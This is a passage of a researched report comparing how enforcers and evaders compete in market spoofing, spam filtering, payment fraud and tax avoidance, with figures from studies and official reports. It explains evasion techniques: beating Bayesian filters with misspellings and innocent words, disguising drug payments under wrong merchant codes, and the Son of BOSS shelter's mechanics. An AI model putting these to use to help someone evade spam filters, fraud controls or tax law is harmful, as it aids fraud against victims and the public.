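Researchers use simulations because few real order records have been identified as manipulation, as Wang and Wellman wrote. Public market data is also anonymous, as Byrd points out, so an outsider can't tell whether the same trader placed a large order to buy and then sold. Exchanges and regulators can see who placed each order. Studies using such records have found spoofing, including widespread spoofing on the Korea Exchange.

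Court records alone would give a misleading answer because they cover only the spoofers whom enforcers caught, who may be the ones who disguised their orders least. A better dataset would add a random sample of trading sessions that investigators had examined closely, whether or not a detector had flagged them. It would also follow each trader across markets and include market makers that investigators had cleared.

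With such data, researchers could measure how far fake orders of different sizes move real prices, and how often a detector flags honest firms. The most useful test would compare spoofers' earnings before and after an exchange retrains its detector. If those who keep spoofing soon earn no more from a trade than they would have without the fake orders, Wang and Wellman's result holds outside the simulation. If they change their methods and keep most of the gain, disguise costs them as little profit as *TradeGauntlet*'s searches suggested. Exchanges and regulators could run this comparison themselves, without publishing any trader's orders.

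## Spam filtering: does the cost of each attempt decide the outcome?

A spoofer who disguises an order gives up part of the gain from one trade, but a spammer earns so little on each message that he has almost nothing to give up. In a campaign that researchers measured from the inside in 2008, spammers had to send more than 12 million messages to make one sale. With such thin margins, a slightly better filter or a more expensive payment service can turn a profit into a loss. But sending is also extremely cheap, so some spammers can respond to a better filter by sending more.

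### Moves and counter-moves

The first filters searched for words on a list, such as "Viagra". They were cheap to run, but someone had to keep the list up to date, and they could block a legitimate message from a doctor writing about the drug. Spammers evaded them at almost no cost with spellings such as "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe", as MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) describes.

In August 2002 the programmer Paul Graham, in *A Plan for Spam*, proposed a Bayesian filter that learns, from a user's own spam and honest mail, how likely a message containing each word is to be spam. If two words have probabilities *a* and *b*, the combined probability is

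*ab* ÷ (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

In Graham's own mail, "sex" had a probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99, in an example that Coding Horror's *Some Plan(s) for Spam* quotes. With no other evidence, a message containing both words scores

(0.97 × 0.99) ÷ (0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01) = 0.9603 ÷ 0.9606 ≈ 99.97%

The full filter applies the same method to the 15 words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5. It gives a new word a probability of 0.4, so misspelling helps a spammer at first. If both words in the example are new to the filter, the score drops to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.36), or about 31%. But once users have marked a few such messages as spam, the misspelling becomes better evidence of spam than the correct word, because hardly anyone except a spammer writes "V1agra". Adding words typical of legitimate email works better. Two words with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 exactly cancel the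 two suspicious ones and bring the score to 50%. Dalvi and colleagues exploited this weakness.

Learning filters also reduced the number of honest messages blocked by mistake. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham reports that a Bayesian filter from 1998 caught 92% of spam but blocked 1.16% of honest messages, while his own caught 99.5% and blocked under 0.03%. Someone who receives 5,000 honest messages a year would lose 58 of them to the first filter and one or two to the second. However, Graham's filter only had to learn one person's mail, which is easier than sorting mail for millions of people.

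Spammers also put their text into pictures, where filters that counted words could not read it. Pictures made each message larger and slower to send. Mail providers had to use computing power to read the text in images or recognise pictures they had seen before, and spammers could respond by varying each picture slightly.

Providers also began to filter mail by sender. According to *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), blocklists of computers known to send spam pushed spammers to relay their mail through other people's machines, which led to modern botnets. Of the 40,864 infected computers the researchers watched in one botnet, 81% appeared on a single blocklist. Most of these were on it before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam, and half of the rest were on it within an hour and a half. But infected computers were cheap to replace. *Click Trajectories*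 (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) gives prices of about 20 cents for one in a Western country and a cent or less for one in Asia.

Sender authentication lets a receiving server check whether the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, authorised the computer that sent a message. Domain owners have to set it up, and mistakes can block legitimate mail. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required it from anyone who sends their users mail in bulk. Authentication makes a bank's exact address harder to forge, but a spammer can buy a new domain for about a dollar and authenticate mail sent from it.

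Large providers now train models on all these signals, along with users' reports. A report takes one click, so providers can learn within hours whether a filter was right. Providers were already doing well before modern AI. In 2007, *Spam and the Ongoing Battle For the Inbox* described anti-spam researchers as "several steps ahead, so far". In Kanich and colleagues' tests a year later, about seven in 100,000 pharmacy messages reached a Gmail inbox, two in 100,000 reached a Yahoo inbox and none reached Hotmail's. Many smaller mail systems seemed to have no effective defence.

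### What 350 million messages earned

Kanich and colleagues measured the income from spam by taking over part of a campaign. The Storm botnet sent instructions to its infected computers through other infected computers that acted as relays. The researchers ran eight of these relays and changed the links in the spam to lead to a harmless copy of the spammers' pharmacy site. The copy recorded who reached the purchase page but took no card details.

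| Stage | Number | Messages sent for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 1 |
| Accepted by a mail server | about 82.7 million | about 4 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | about 33,000 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | about 12.4 million |

The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days. The researchers estimated that they had handled about 1.5% of the botnet's traffic, so the whole campaign probably took in about $7,000 a day.

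Spammers usually advertise someone else's shop for a commission. A 50% commission on the 28 sales would have earned them about $1,366. Hiring someone to send the messages would have cost more than $25,000 at the going rate of just under $80 per million. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that the spammers owned the botnet themselves. They concluded that spammers' margins might be thin enough for new defences to hurt them, but warned strongly against applying the sales rate to other campaigns. With only 28 sales, chance alone could have moved the rate by about a third in either direction.

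### The break-even point

Suppose a campaign has a fixed cost *F*, each message costs *c* to send, a share *d* of messages is delivered, and each delivered message earns *r* on average. Getting one message delivered costs *c* ÷ *d*, so the number of delivered messages needed to break even is

*F* ÷ (*r* − *c* ÷ *d*)

In the Storm campaign, *d* was 23.8%, counting a message as delivered if a mail server accepted it, and *r* was about $16.50 per million after halving the revenue. The table adds two invented costs, $1,000 to set up the campaign and $2 to send each million messages.

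| Share delivered | Delivered messages needed | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| 23.8% | 123 million | 518 million |
| 17.8%, after a filter blocks a quarter of them | 188 million | about 1.06 billion |
| 11.9%, after a filter blocks half of them | never breaks even | never breaks even |

If a filter blocks a quarter of the messages that used to get through, the spammer needs a campaign roughly twice as large, and if it blocks half, the spammer loses money on every extra message.

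But if sending is free, as it nearly is for someone who already owns a botnet, the spammer needs about 61 million delivered messages to break even, no matter how good the filter is. If the filter blocks half of what used to get through, the spammer can still break even by sending 509 million messages instead of 254 million. Kanich and colleagues wrote that filters had led spammers to send even more. Filters therefore work best alongside measures that make sending expensive, such as blocklists that force spammers to keep replacing computers.

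### The cost to everyone else

Spam costs other people far more than it earns for spammers. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Others therefore lost about $100 for every dollar of spam revenue, and the ratio would be higher if it included costs outside the United States.

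A tiny fee per message could make this kind of spam unprofitable if spammers had to pay it. The Storm campaign grossed about $7.90 per million messages, so a fee of a thousandth of a cent per message, or $10 per million, would have exceeded its revenue. Someone who sends 10,000 messages a year would pay 10 cents. But a botnet sends spam from other people's computers, so the owners of those computers would be charged instead of the spammer.

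### Pressure on payments

Levchenko and colleagues looked for a part of the business that spammers would find harder to replace. From August to October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam, identified sites selling drugs, replica goods and software, and placed more than 100 orders. One Viagra advertisement led to a site with a Russian domain on a server in Brazil. The payment went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

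A new domain cost about a dollar and hosting started at $30 a month. But opening a merchant account, which a shop needs to accept cards, took days or weeks, and few banks wanted spam-advertised shops as customers. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to banks like these. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that closing the three banks wouldn't end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

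The shops had little room for higher costs. Savage (2013), one of the researchers behind *Click Trajectories*, put profit at about 16.3% of revenue for an affiliate programme, the business that runs the shops and pays spammers their commission. An increase in the payment processor's fee from 10% of revenue to 20% would take more than half of that profit.

Brand owners and card networks soon put pressure on payments, and *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) measured the results. A brand owner ordered from a shop that sold counterfeits of its products, so the card network could identify the shop's bank. The network then told the bank to act or face fines. An order cost a few tens of dollars, and the shop's account with the bank usually disappeared within 30 days. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for several months, and a seller who lost an account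 could forfeit that money too, in many cases more than $1 million.

The researchers kept placing orders for two years. When a seller stopped using an account, they recorded what happened to their next order.

| Next order | Software, no complaint | Software, after complaint | Drugs, no complaint | Drugs, after complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 41% | 13% | 35% | 9% |
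| Went through a different bank | 41% | 50% | 47% | 78% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 38% | 18% | 13% |
| Accounts | 44 | 16 | 141 | 32 |

Drug sellers often moved to another bank after a complaint, but they were no more likely to stop selling than those who drew no complaints. Software sellers were twice as likely to stop after a complaint, though that is only six accounts out of 16, and the brand owners didn't choose their targets at random. Messages from the sellers also suggest that complaints could shut programmes down. One programme told its spammers that its bank had "stopped working" and that it was closing while it looked for another. A forum member later wrote that all the counterfeit software programmes had closed, although at least two survived by dropping the complaining company's products.

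McCoy and colleagues credited the software campaign's success to its persistent pursuit of every seller and every new account. The drug trade was larger and more profitable, and its sellers found ways around the pressure. Some disguised drug sales as cosmetics or groceries, and the share of drug payments with the correct category code fell from close to 90% in 2010 to about 30% by mid-2012. Others demanded photo identification to keep out undercover buyers. These tactics hurt sales, and one spammer complained that only about 10% of orders were now going through.

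Payment pressure thus nearly shut down a line of business that years of filtering had left profitable. But this pressure works only if a brand owner keeps complaining, and only on spam that sells something by card. Password thieves don't need a merchant account, and neither do scammers who persuade victims to make a bank transfer.

### AI-written messages

Spammers used software to vary their wording before language models existed. The Storm botnet built each message from templates and word lists so that no two were alike. A language model does this better and avoids the spelling mistakes that used to help readers spot spam. But the message still has to come from a computer and usually contains a link, so a filter can use the source and the link to identify spam even if the text looks innocent.

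Language models probably matter more for phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords or money, because they make it cheap to tailor a message to one person. Suppose one in 500 people who receive a tailored message loses $1,000, so a delivered message earns $2 on average. If researching and writing it takes $5 of someone's time, sending it loses money even without a filter. If AI cuts the cost to 10 cents, the messages are profitable if more than 5% get through. The bulk campaign in the break-even table needed about 12%, so a filter good enough to stop bulk spam may still leave tailored messages profitable.

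In 2024 Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen, Bruce Schneier and others tested AI-written phishing on 101 people. Only 12% of recipients clicked a link in ordinary phishing messages, but 54% did in messages that AI researched and wrote without human help, the same share as for messages by human experts. Each group had only about 25 people, so the match with the experts is only approximate, and the AI models are now old. The experiment also didn't test how many of the messages a large provider's filter would have stopped.

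Criminals seem to have adopted AI mainly for bulk mail at first. Barracuda, an email security company, and university researchers analysed malicious messages the company had caught. They estimated that by April 2025 AI was writing about half of the spam, but only about 14% of the messages that impersonated a colleague or business partner to obtain money. The estimates rely on AI-detection software, which makes mistakes, and they leave out messages that Barracuda missed.

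### Did the filters win?

The big mail providers have largely won against bulk advertising, if winning means keeping it out of the inbox. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malicious software. Outsiders can't easily check this figure, because a provider can't count the messages that neither its filter nor its users recognised as unwanted. Even a 0.1% failure rate leaves room for a lot of harm. Google has said it blocks almost 15 billion unwanted messages a day, and at that rate about 15 million would get through.

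The volume of spam doesn't reliably show whether spammers or filters are winning. The security company Kaspersky classed a little under half of the world's email as spam in 2024, compared with more than 80% around 2010. But spammers pay almost nothing to send email, so they can respond to effective filters by sending more, and a few targeted messages can do more damage than millions of advertisements.

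The evidence is consistent with a shift toward fewer, better-targeted messages, but doesn't prove it. The cost of each attempt explains why bulk spam was so vulnerable, and cheap personalised messages weaken that defence. To test whether attackers shifted, providers could take a random sample of all incoming mail, including what they reject, have people label it, and link it to victims' later reports of losses. If losses per mailbox from targeted messages rose as losses from bulk mail fell, that would indicate that attackers had changed methods rather than given up.

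A controlled experiment could measure AI's contribution. Researchers would send volunteers three kinds of harmless messages through several providers' ordinary filters: bulk messages, messages targeted by people and messages targeted by AI. They would record the cost of each message, the share delivered and the share that led to a click, which would supply most of the numbers in the break-even formula. Repeating the test after the filters had learned from users' reports would show how long AI's advantage lasts.

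## Payment fraud: do fast feedback and liability favour the enforcer?

Banks, like mail providers, learn from their users' complaints, and a complaint about a payment involves money that someone may have to refund. Card fraud has fallen by about a third as a share of spending in both Britain and France over the past decade. But criminals now take more by persuading customers to make the payment themselves, and banks often learn of those scams much later.

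### One payment through the model

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to order a £100 pair of shoes. The shop's payment company asks the bank that issued the card to approve the payment, and the bank has less than a second to answer. The bank's software works out features such as whether the device is new, how the amount compares with the customer's usual spending, how many payments the card has made in the past hour, and how often customers have disputed payments to that shop.

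A model turns the features into a score. In a much simplified version, two payments in 1,000 are fraudulent, so the odds of fraud start at 2 to 998. If a new device is five times as common in fraudulent payments as in honest ones, and a new delivery address four times as common, the odds rise to

(2 ÷ 998) × 5 × 4 ≈ 0.04

This is a probability of just under 4%. (Real models also learn how features combine.) If the bank declines only payments with a probability above 5%, it approves this one and the thief gets the shoes.

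Three weeks later the customer notices the payment and disputes it. The bank refunds the money and labels the payment as fraud. When the bank next retrains its model, it uses that label and treats undisputed payments as honest. The retrained model then gives payments like this one a higher fraud score.

### Late and missing labels

Label delay is the time before the bank learns whether its decision was right. Suppose thieves get 570 payments past a bank in a month and customers report 60% of them within 30 days. A bank that retrains its model at that point treats the other 228 as honest. If it waits three months, the labels are more accurate, but the model hasn't been trained on the thieves' latest methods.

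A declined payment usually produces no label, because there is no charge to dispute. If the model wrongly rates a new online shop as risky and the bank declines every order, the bank may never find out that the customers were honest. To get labels, the bank can approve a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise decline. If it would decline 3,840 payments, approving 1% of them would produce about 38 labels. If a third of those are fraudulent and each is worth £100, this costs about £1,300. The bank accepts a short-term loss to learn, like the third enforcer in Che and colleagues' model.

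The delay is longer for scams in which the customer sends the money. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), a review commissioned by Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), examined scams from 2023. Only 80% of the losses reported by late 2025 had been reported within six months of the scam. For investment scams, the delay may average 18 months, based on 594 cases from a company that represents victims.

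### Card fraud since 2015

The table gives fraud as a percentage of the value of card transactions. The French rates, which include cash withdrawals, come from the totals in the *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) of OSMP, the country's payment security observatory. The British rates come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) of UK Finance, the banks' trade association.

| Year | France | UK |
|---|---|---|
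| 2015 | 0.074% | – |
| 2016 | 0.068% | 0.084% |
| 2017 | 0.058% | 0.083% |
| 2018 | 0.062% | 0.070% |
| 2019 | 0.064% | 0.084% |
| 2020 | 0.068% | 0.076% |
| 2021 | 0.059% | 0.063% |
| 2022 | 0.053% | 0.060% |
| 2023 | 0.053% | 0.058% |
| 2024 | 0.053% | 0.060% |
| 2025 | 0.047% | 0.057% |

Enforcers are slowly winning by this measure, though British card losses have barely changed, from £618 million in 2016 to £595 million in 2025. Thieves had to work harder for that money, because the average loss per card fell from about £340 to £158 while the number of defrauded cards doubled to 3.8 million. Banks refund almost all of these customers, but twice as many cards now need reporting and cancelling.

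Better detection explains only part of the fall. UK banks estimate that they stopped 61% of attempted card fraud by value in 2016 and 69% in 2025. By a rough calculation from these figures, about half of the fall in the British rate came from banks stopping a larger share of fraud, and half from attempts growing more slowly than spending. The estimate of fraud stopped is less reliable than the loss figure, because banks can't always confirm that a payment they declined was fraudulent.

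### Why a bank might stop at 0.057%

A bank could reduce fraud further by declining more payments, but it would also turn away more honest customers. Suppose it handles a million payments of £100 and faces 1,850 fraud attempts, roughly in line with British rates for 2025. The numbers of honest payments and the effect of declining more payments are invented.

| | Decline above 5% | Decline above 3% |
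|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments stopped | 1,280 | 1,430 |
| Fraudulent payments approved | 570 | 420 |
| Fraud losses | £57,000 (0.057%) | £42,000 (0.042%) |
| Honest payments declined | 2,560 | 6,560 |

The stricter threshold would catch the thief with the shoes. It would save £15,000 but block 4,000 more honest payments. If each of those costs the bank £5 in lost fees, phone calls and customers who switch to another card, the total is £20,000 and the bank will keep the old threshold. The change would save the bank money only if each blocked payment cost less than £3.75.

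So a steady fraud rate may partly reflect what banks choose to tolerate. A better model would change that choice. If it caught the same 150 extra frauds while blocking only 2,000 more honest payments, the extra blocking would cost £10,000 and the bank would gain from it.

The bank's calculation also leaves out the sale the shop loses when a payment is declined and any trouble the customer has at the checkout, so the bank may decline too many payments. If the shop bears the fraud loss, however, the bank saves nothing by declining a payment and may approve too many.

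Recent French experience supports the idea that the level of fraud is partly a choice. In June 2024 OSMP began restricting online card payments made without either strong authentication, which requires at least two proofs of identity, or 3-D Secure, which lets the customer's bank check the payment. The fraud rate on domestic payments of this kind fell from 0.18% in 2024 to 0.13% in 2025, so banks and shops could evidently have prevented some of this fraud earlier.

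The French restrictions also affected card payments by phone and post. The total value of these payments fell by 21% in 2025, but the value of fraud among them fell by only 7%. This shows how a restriction can reduce honest activity faster than fraud. The difference doesn't measure lost sales, because customers may have moved to safer ways of paying.

### Where the fraud went

Displacement happens when evaders move from a defended channel to a less defended one. Chip cards are harder to counterfeit because a thief can't easily copy the chip. UK losses to counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, and UK Finance credits chips for a decline that began in 2008. Over the same period, losses on remote purchases made with stolen card details fell only from £432 million to £424 million, and the number of cases more than doubled.

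British shops had adopted chip cards well before 2016, so these figures show where fraud ended up more clearly than they show it moving. Online shopping was also growing. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, found that remote payments made up about 28% of card spending but 83% of card fraud in 2024.

Counterfeiters also moved abroad, to places where a copied magnetic stripe still works. In 2025 the fraud rate on in-person payments with French cards was 0.008% in France and 0.141% outside the European Economic Area. OSMP attributes the difference to weaker technology outside the area, such as stripe readers.

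Strong authentication seems to have caused a second shift. A stolen card number is no longer enough for many online payments, and the fraud rate on French cards used online has halved since 2020. But criminals can still phone customers, pose as the bank's fraud department and persuade them to approve a payment. OSMP estimates this kind of fraud by adding fraud on strongly authenticated card payments to fraud on transfers through online banking. The total rose from €269 million in 2021 to €516 million in 2025, or from 21.6% to 41.6% of all payment fraud.

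These shares imply that total fraud stayed at about €1.24 billion. Manipulation rose by about €250 million, while all other fraud fell by about the same amount. The match is partly a coincidence, because some of the fall was in cheque fraud, which has little to do with online authentication. The estimate also includes transfers that thieves made themselves after stealing a customer's login. But French card spending grew by 28% over the same period, so the flat total suggests that the defences had some effect, even though much of the fraud moved elsewhere.

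The same shift appears across Europe, where manipulated customers accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2023 and 74% in 2024, according to the EBA and ECB. In a press release on their report, the ECB (2025) said that strong authentication was effective against the frauds it was designed to stop, but that manipulation would need new measures.

Scammers have also changed the stories they tell. British banks now check whether the name a customer enters matches the account, which helps when a criminal tries to redirect money meant for a solicitor or a builder. The share of UK scam losses from scams of this kind, including impersonation of banks and police, fell from more than half in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. Losses from fake sellers, investments, romances and fees rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. A name check does little when the customer knows the name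 on the account and trusts its holder.

### Making banks pay for scams

A bank has less reason to prevent a loss that its customers bear. In 2024 customers in the European Economic Area bore about 85% of losses from fraudulent transfers but only 38% of those from card fraud, according to the EBA and ECB.

Suppose a bank's accounts receive £10 million a year from scam victims at other banks. A system costing £1 million would find enough of the criminals' accounts to cut that by £4 million. If the bank owes victims nothing, buying the system only costs it money. If it has to refund half of what they lose, the system saves it £2 million in refunds.

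Since 7 October 2024 the UK has required this kind of sharing. The customer's bank must normally refund a scam victim within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and the receiving bank pays half. Banks may deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who took too little care, but they can do neither if a customer's vulnerability made the scam harder to resist. The rules cover domestic transfers by individuals, charities and very small businesses, but not payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

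Many large banks already refunded customers under a voluntary code, but receiving banks generally paid nothing. Frontier Economics estimated that in the first year of the rules, scam losses on the main instant-payment network were about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that banks refunded rose from 54% to 65%, which includes scams outside the rules. The PSR (2026) reported that by the end of March, victims had recovered £316 million, or 88% of their losses on claims that qualified.

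The rules applied to every bank at once, so there was no control group, but the differences between banks fit the incentive. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. Some of that difference may be chance, since firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway. Interviews also support the incentive explanation, with one firm calling the refund requirement "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls.

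UK Finance's figures, which show scam losses rising by 19% in 2025 to £576 million, seem to contradict this. But UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the case, while Frontier Economics counted it when the customer paid. Many investment scams in the 2025 figures therefore probably took place before the rules began. Without investment scams, UK Finance's total was £352 million in 2023 and £355 million in 2025. These totals include payments abroad, which the rules don't cover.

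To make a fair comparison despite the delay, Frontier Economics counted only losses that customers had reported within six months. It therefore couldn't tell whether investment scams, the most costly kind in UK Finance's figures, had fallen.

Some fraud probably moved to payments the rules don't cover. Consumers' losses on payments abroad rose from about £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Banks' extra costs were £44–56 million a year, less than the £73 million saving. But if the rules caused all of the £39 million rise in losses abroad, and scams that customers had yet to report fell in line with the others, the net result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics still thinks the benefits probably exceed the costs, because scams would likely have grown without the rules.

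### Do refunds make customers careless?

A customer who suspects a 10% chance that a £5,000 payment is a scam faces an expected loss of £500. If banks refund 88% of such losses, the expected loss falls to £60, and the customer has less reason to spend time checking. Refunds can also tempt customers to invent scams.

The evidence so far doesn't show either problem on a large scale. Banks refused about 3% of claims because customers had taken too little care, and 0.5% of claims by value because the customer had made up the scam. But refusals are a poor measure of care, because banks told Frontier Economics that the standard of care was hard to apply. One bank refused more than a quarter of cases for too little care, while others refused none for that reason. A few banks also suspected more false claims than they could prove.

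A January 2025 survey gives a better reason to doubt that customers had become careless. Only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, and the rest could hardly have relaxed because of it. Carelessness could therefore grow as more people hear about refunds. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* schedules a formal consultation on the policy for December 2026.

### Measuring AI's part

The official loss figures sort fraud by payment method and type of deception, so they don't measure how much of it involves AI, but some categories offer indirect evidence. Deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of a real person's face or voice) should help criminals pose as a company's boss or a bank employee. Yet UK losses from fake bosses fell to £5.6 million in 2025, the lowest since 2021, and losses from fake police and bank staff were the lowest since 2020. Cases of criminals opening card accounts with stolen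 or fake documents fell by 13%.

Criminals may still be using deepfakes, since better defences could hide the effect. Synthetic identities, which combine real and invented details, are also hard to count because there may be no real customer to complain, so the bank might record the loss as an unpaid debt. Romance and investment scams, where AI could keep up long conversations with many victims, did reach record levels in the UK, but many of the cases banks closed in 2025 had begun earlier.

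Companies that sell fraud detection make stronger claims. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin describe criminals using deepfakes to open accounts and AI to personalise and automate attacks. BioCatch counted 62% more scam attempts at nine British institutions in 2025, but the foreword gives no figure for the share that used AI. Tennant nevertheless says in *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report* that AI drives much of the growth in fraud. Frontier Economics also assumes AI would have increased scams without the refund rules, but says it can't quantify the effect.

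A survey by the research firm Javelin put combined losses from identity fraud and scams at $38 billion in 2025, $9 billion less than in 2024, according to nocash.ro's *Fraud losses stabilize, but AI-driven threats are eroding trust* (2026). But fraud involving new accounts surged, which would fit wider use of synthetic identities. The totals don't show what part AI played.

The effect of banks' own AI is hard to isolate too. UK losses from telephone banking fraud fell by 53% in 2025, to £7.9 million, the lowest on record. UK Finance partly credits software that recognises customers' voices, which voice cloning might have been expected to defeat. But customers also use telephone banking less than they did.

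French card data offer a better test of risk scoring in general. Banks can exempt payments they consider low-risk from strong authentication. In 2025, the exempted domestic payments that went through 3-D Secure had a fraud rate of 0.03%, compared with 0.06% for those with strong authentication. Banks can therefore identify many safe payments and spare those customers the extra step, though simple rules, such as a limit on the amount, may explain some of the difference.

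One British firm told Frontier Economics that after it introduced new machine-learning models, its scam losses were about half what it had forecast. It had also added payment delays and clearer warnings, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the models. A bank could measure a new model's contribution by randomly assigning each payment to the old or new model. After allowing time for customers to report fraud, it could compare the losses under each model and the number of honest payments each one stopped.

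## Tax avoidance: who gains when AI can search the law for gaps?

Victims usually tell a bank about fraud it has missed, but a tax authority may never learn of an avoidance scheme it has missed. When it does find one, the courts can take a decade to decide whether the scheme broke any rule. If the scheme was lawful, a better detector won't help, because there is no breach to detect. But the government can change the law so that the scheme stops working the following year.

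The most important AI here is therefore a model that can read law. A tax planner (anyone who designs arrangements to reduce tax) could use one to find gaps, and a government could use the same model to find them first.

### The life of a tax shelter

Son of BOSS, one of the largest American tax shelters, went through every stage of the contest. It grew out of an earlier shelter called the "bond and option sales strategy" (BOSS). Law firms, accounting firms and investment banks sold the new version in the late 1990s and 2000 to people with a large one-time capital gain, according to Accounting Today's *Strong Response to "Son of Boss" Settlement Initiative* (2004).

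The shelter used options, contracts that give their holder the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. The investor put a purchased option into a partnership, which also took over an option the investor had sold to someone else (Mondaq, 2004). The investor counted the cost of the purchased option as part of the price of the partnership stake, but left out the obligation from the sold option.

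Suppose an investor has made $10 million from selling a business. The investor buys an option for $10.1 million and sells a nearly identical one for $10 million, so the pair costs $100,000. Once both are in the partnership, the investor claims to have paid $10.1 million for a stake worth about $100,000. Selling the stake produces a $10 million loss on paper, which cancels the gain on the business. At the 20% rate then in force for long-term gains, this saves $2 million in tax.

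In August 2000 the IRS declared the deals abusive and ordered promoters to keep lists of their investors, according to the IRS's *Strong Response to “Son of Boss” Settlement Initiative*. The agency used lists from promoters to find investors. By 2004 the IRS knew of deals that had understated tax by more than $6 billion, before interest and penalties.

In May 2004 the IRS offered to settle with investors, without the usual administrative appeal. Its *Son of Boss Settlement Initiative* (IRS, 2004) required them to give up the whole claimed loss and pay interest. They also had to pay a 10% penalty, or 20% if they had used other listed shelters. Investors who had already disclosed the deal under an earlier programme paid no penalty. Anyone who refused to settle risked a penalty of up to 40%.

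By March 2005 the IRS had collected $3.2 billion from 1,165 investors, about two-thirds of those involved. The typical payment was almost $1 million, according to Accounting Today's *A New Trickle Down?*, and one investor paid more than $100 million. LawFuel reported that the IRS barred about 200 others from settling because they had helped market the shelter. The IRS expected to collect a little over $3.5 billion in total, including interest and penalties, which was well under the full $6 billion in tax.

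The penalties were also low for a gamble of this size. The investor in the example gains $2 million if nobody looks and, under the 10% penalty, loses $200,000 if the IRS does. Ignoring fees and interest, the shelter is worth trying unless the chance of getting caught exceeds

2 ÷ (2 + 0.2) ≈ 91%

With a 40% penalty, the figure is still 71%.

Courts generally refused to allow the losses of investors who held out, because the deals had no real purpose apart from tax. But some investors escaped because the IRS ran out of time. The usual three-year limit was too short for it to deal with everyone it had identified, so it argued for the six-year limit for omitted income. In 2012 the Supreme Court rejected this by five votes to four in a Son of BOSS case, *United States v. Home Concrete & Supply*, holding that overstating the cost of an asset isn't the same as leaving out income. Congress changed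 the rule in 2015, 15 years after the IRS's notice.

### Making people report schemes

The investor lists were part of a disclosure regime, rules that make people report schemes so that the tax authority doesn't have to find them by audit. In the US, anyone who takes part in a transaction the IRS has listed as abusive must report it, as the easement investors had to. Their advisers must also report it and keep lists of clients.

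UK rules dating from 2004 require promoters to tell HMRC about a scheme if it has certain features, such as a condition of secrecy or a fee tied to the tax saved, even if HMRC hasn't already listed it. The promoter generally has five days after offering the scheme to explain how it works. HMRC then issues a number that users put on their tax returns, so it knows who used the scheme if it later challenges it.

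HMRC can also order promoters to stop selling a scheme. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) records eight of these stop notices, down from 40 the year before, and attributes the fall largely to stopping schemes earlier by other means. HMRC published details of 69 schemes and 68 promoters. Since 2021 it has imposed about £42 million in penalties on promoters who ignored stop notices.

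These methods work best when a promoter sells one scheme to many people, as with Son of BOSS. AI could design a different scheme for each client, leaving no promoter to report it and no list of investors to obtain. UK rules generally require the user to report a scheme that has no promoter, but someone who got the idea from a chatbot may not know about this duty or may ignore it.

### General anti-avoidance rules

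A general anti-avoidance rule is a broad standard that denies tax benefits to arrangements made mainly or abusively to obtain them. It lets a court reject a scheme that no legislator had thought of.

The UK's rule, in force since 2013, applies to arrangements that have a tax advantage as a main purpose and are abusive, meaning that nobody could reasonably regard them as a reasonable course of action. HMRC must ask an independent panel for an opinion before using the rule. The penalty is 60% of the tax avoided so, by the same arithmetic as before, a scheme loses money on average once the chance of getting caught exceeds about 63%.

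The US has had a narrower equivalent since 2010. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's position apart from its tax effects, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than tax. The penalty is 20%, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the relevant facts. Son of BOSS would probably fail this test, since nobody would set up a partnership to hold $100,000 worth of almost offsetting options without the $2 million tax saving.

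Such standards make it less useful to search for gaps with AI, because a plan that satisfies the wording of every specific provision can still fail. But AI could also help a planner invent a convincing business purpose. And the standards don't cover choices that the legislature meant to offer, such as saving in a pension, so taxpayers and tax authorities can always argue about which choices those are.

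### What the tax gap shows

The obvious figure to check for who is winning is the tax gap, the difference between the tax legally due and the tax paid. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026) puts the UK gap at 6.4% of the tax due in 2024–25, or £59.2 billion, down from 7.5% in 2005–06. But ICAEW's *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities* (2026) gives a low point of 5.2% in 2017–18. Some of the rise since then may not be real, because HMRC suspects that it underestimated small companies' unpaid corporation tax before 2019–20.

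HMRC also revises its estimates heavily, as figures in HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) show.

| Tax year | Estimate in 2024 | Estimate in 2025 | Estimate in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 4.8% | 5.7% | 6.6% |
| 2023–24 | – | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| 2024–25 | – | – | 6.4% |

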